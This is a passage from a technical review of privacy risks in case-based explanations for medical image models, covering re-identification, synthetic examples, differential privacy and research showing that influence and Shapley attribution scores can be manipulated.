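A medical image can identify a patient even after the name is removed. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it was right 95.55% of the time (*Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*). Someone who has one X-ray of a known patient could use such a network to look for that patient among the training cases shown.

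*Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) requires that a disguised image stay readable to people, not identify the patient, and keep the signs of disease. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023), in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement*, try to meet all three requirements. Their method uses a network to encode an image as three lists of numbers, one for identity, one for disease and one for everything else, then replaces the identity list with a synthetic one and redraws the image.

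On chest X-rays, this cut an automatic recogniser's accuracy at identifying the patient from 77% to 11%, while a disease classifier's accuracy fell only from 82% to 78%. But a better recogniser might still identify some patients. Packhäuser and colleagues' higher figure suggests that better ones exist, although their test and data were different. The redrawn image also differs from the one the model learned from, and Montenegro and Cardoso did not test whether it would have the same influence on a classifier.

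*Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues, 2024) shows wholly synthetic cases instead. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model without exchanging patients' data, so one hospital cannot display another's X-rays. The study used three public X-ray collections to represent hospitals and trained a separate image generator on each. For each new patient, the program displayed the three most similar synthetic X-rays from each generator.

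One radiologist assessed the examples for five test images. The radiologist's ranking was closer to the model's than to one based on a standard measure of image similarity, and the radiologist did not realise that the examples were synthetic. The shared classifier had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.716, compared with 0.857 for the same kind of model trained on pooled data. Some of that loss came from noise added to protect privacy and some from training on separate collections, but the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

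Latorre and colleagues added this noise only when training the classifier, leaving their image generators without this protection. Those generators were diffusion models, which can memorise individual training images, as *Protecting Sensitive Data in Image Synthesis via PAC-Private Adaptation for Diffusion Models* (2026) points out. *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling* (2026) describes a generator that rejects synthetic scans too close to real ones. Rejecting these scans lowers the risk but gives no formal guarantee.

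Even a perfectly private synthetic X-ray gives no evidence of which images the classifier learned from, and neither do the pictures that ProDG generates. Another option is to show only records from people who consented. Those examples are real, but the most similar or influential record may belong to someone who refused, and the program would then have to show a weaker match.

### What differential privacy rules out

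Differential privacy is the standard formal guarantee. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Prototypes for Imbalanced Transfer Learning*, define it by comparing two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. A procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs $S$,

$$P[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

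Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean more privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1.

This definition practically rules out displaying real training records. Suppose a system displays a patient's record with probability $p$. If that record were not in the data, the probability would be zero, so the inequality requires $p \le \delta$, and $\delta$ is normally tiny. Training the classifier with differential privacy doesn't help, because the system still retrieves the record from the original data to display it. The conflict is more fundamental for influential points, which noticeably change a prediction, because strong differential privacy limits how much any one record can change.

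Wahdany and colleagues build a classifier that assigns each new image to the class of the nearest private prototype. In one version, the prototype is the average embedding of the class plus random noise. The typical size of the noise is proportional to $1/n$ for a class of $n$ images, so a class of 10 gets 100 times as much noise as a class of 1,000. The resulting prototype is a list of numbers that a user cannot view as an image.

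The other version picks a public image to represent each private class. It scores each candidate by computing 1 plus its cosine similarity to each private image in the class, then adding these values to get $u$. To guarantee a privacy level of $\varepsilon$, it can choose candidates with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon u/4}$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 1$ and one candidate's average similarity to the class is 0.1 higher than another's. The more similar candidate is about 12 times as likely to be chosen if the class has 100 private images, but only about 1.3 times as likely if it has 10.

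The classifier uses the public image to make its decision, so the image is a faithful example of how the classifier works. But it cannot reveal a fault in the private data, such as a wood thrush labelled "robin". Wahdany and colleagues report strong accuracy on four image datasets, including when some classes are much smaller than others. They also cite evidence that standard training with differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups, because the noise masks their weak signal. Unusual people therefore risk exposure without differential privacy or worse predictions with it.

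### Changing which points get the credit

Influence scores can be wrong by accident, and some people also have reasons to distort them. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) considers a company that trains a model on data from several sellers and pays more for more influential items. If the company invented scores to secretly favour one seller, an auditor could detect this by requesting scores for enough test cases. The company could instead train a slightly different model for which the correctly calculated scores favour that seller.

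Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard sets of photographs, using linear classifiers trained on a network's embeddings. From each set, they picked 50 training images at random and tried to make each one the most influential. They succeeded, while losing at most three points of accuracy, for 64% of the images from CIFAR-10, 74% from a set of everyday objects and 88% from a set of pets. Giving the chosen image more weight in training never worked within that limit.

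The paper suggests that this manipulation is possible because many models can make nearly the same predictions but have different influential points. But it also proves that in some datasets certain points can never reach the top of the influence ranking, whichever logistic regression the company uses. The manipulation also became less precise when the scores came from test images that the manipulator had not seen, so an auditor should choose the test data.

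In a second experiment, researchers manipulated scores that were later used to reweight training data and make a model fairer. On standard datasets about income, credit and reoffending, the manipulation widened the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions by up to 16 percentage points, while accuracy stayed about the same.

Someone who controls only part of the data can also gain credit. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) simulated federated learning with ten participants on standard image datasets. A server scored each participant's contribution using a version of the Shapley value. The participant with the lowest score then mixed specially made synthetic images into its training data. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, it rose from last place to between second and seventh. In one case, its share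 of the credit rose from 5% to 17%.

Gao and colleagues say the shared model kept its accuracy, but accuracy fell in six of the nine cases, by up to 4.4 points. In another case it rose by 7.1 points, so the synthetic images may have improved the model. The higher score could then be partly right as a measure of usefulness, but it would still be a misleading basis for paying for real data. Participants who already ranked highly gained little.

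### Audits and payments

Gao and colleagues give the example of a group of hospitals that divides reimbursement according to each site's contribution. Neither they nor Yadav and colleagues attacked a real payment scheme, and Yadav and colleagues tested only linear models. Still, their results are a good reason not to rely on attribution scores alone when the people who train the model or supply the data stand to gain, because the scores may have been manipulated even if the model is accurate.

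Yadav and colleagues propose two defences but do not test them. One is a cryptographic proof, which can keep the data private, that the company followed the agreed training procedure. The other is a check that the model is at a minimum of its training loss, as influence functions assume. This check suits logistic regression, but it would also flag the many neural networks that were trained honestly but stopped early.

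An auditor who has the training data could also retrain the model and recalculate the scores. But for a neural network, a mismatch would be hard to interpret because training runs ordinarily differ. In federated learning, the auditor would not have the data, and a proof of correct training would help only if it also covered where each participant's images came from.

Gao and colleagues know of no defence designed to protect participants' scores in federated learning. They tried a standard filter that discards unusual-looking contributions, and it caught the dishonest participant in at most 2% of training rounds, compared with the 10% expected from picking one of the ten participants at random.
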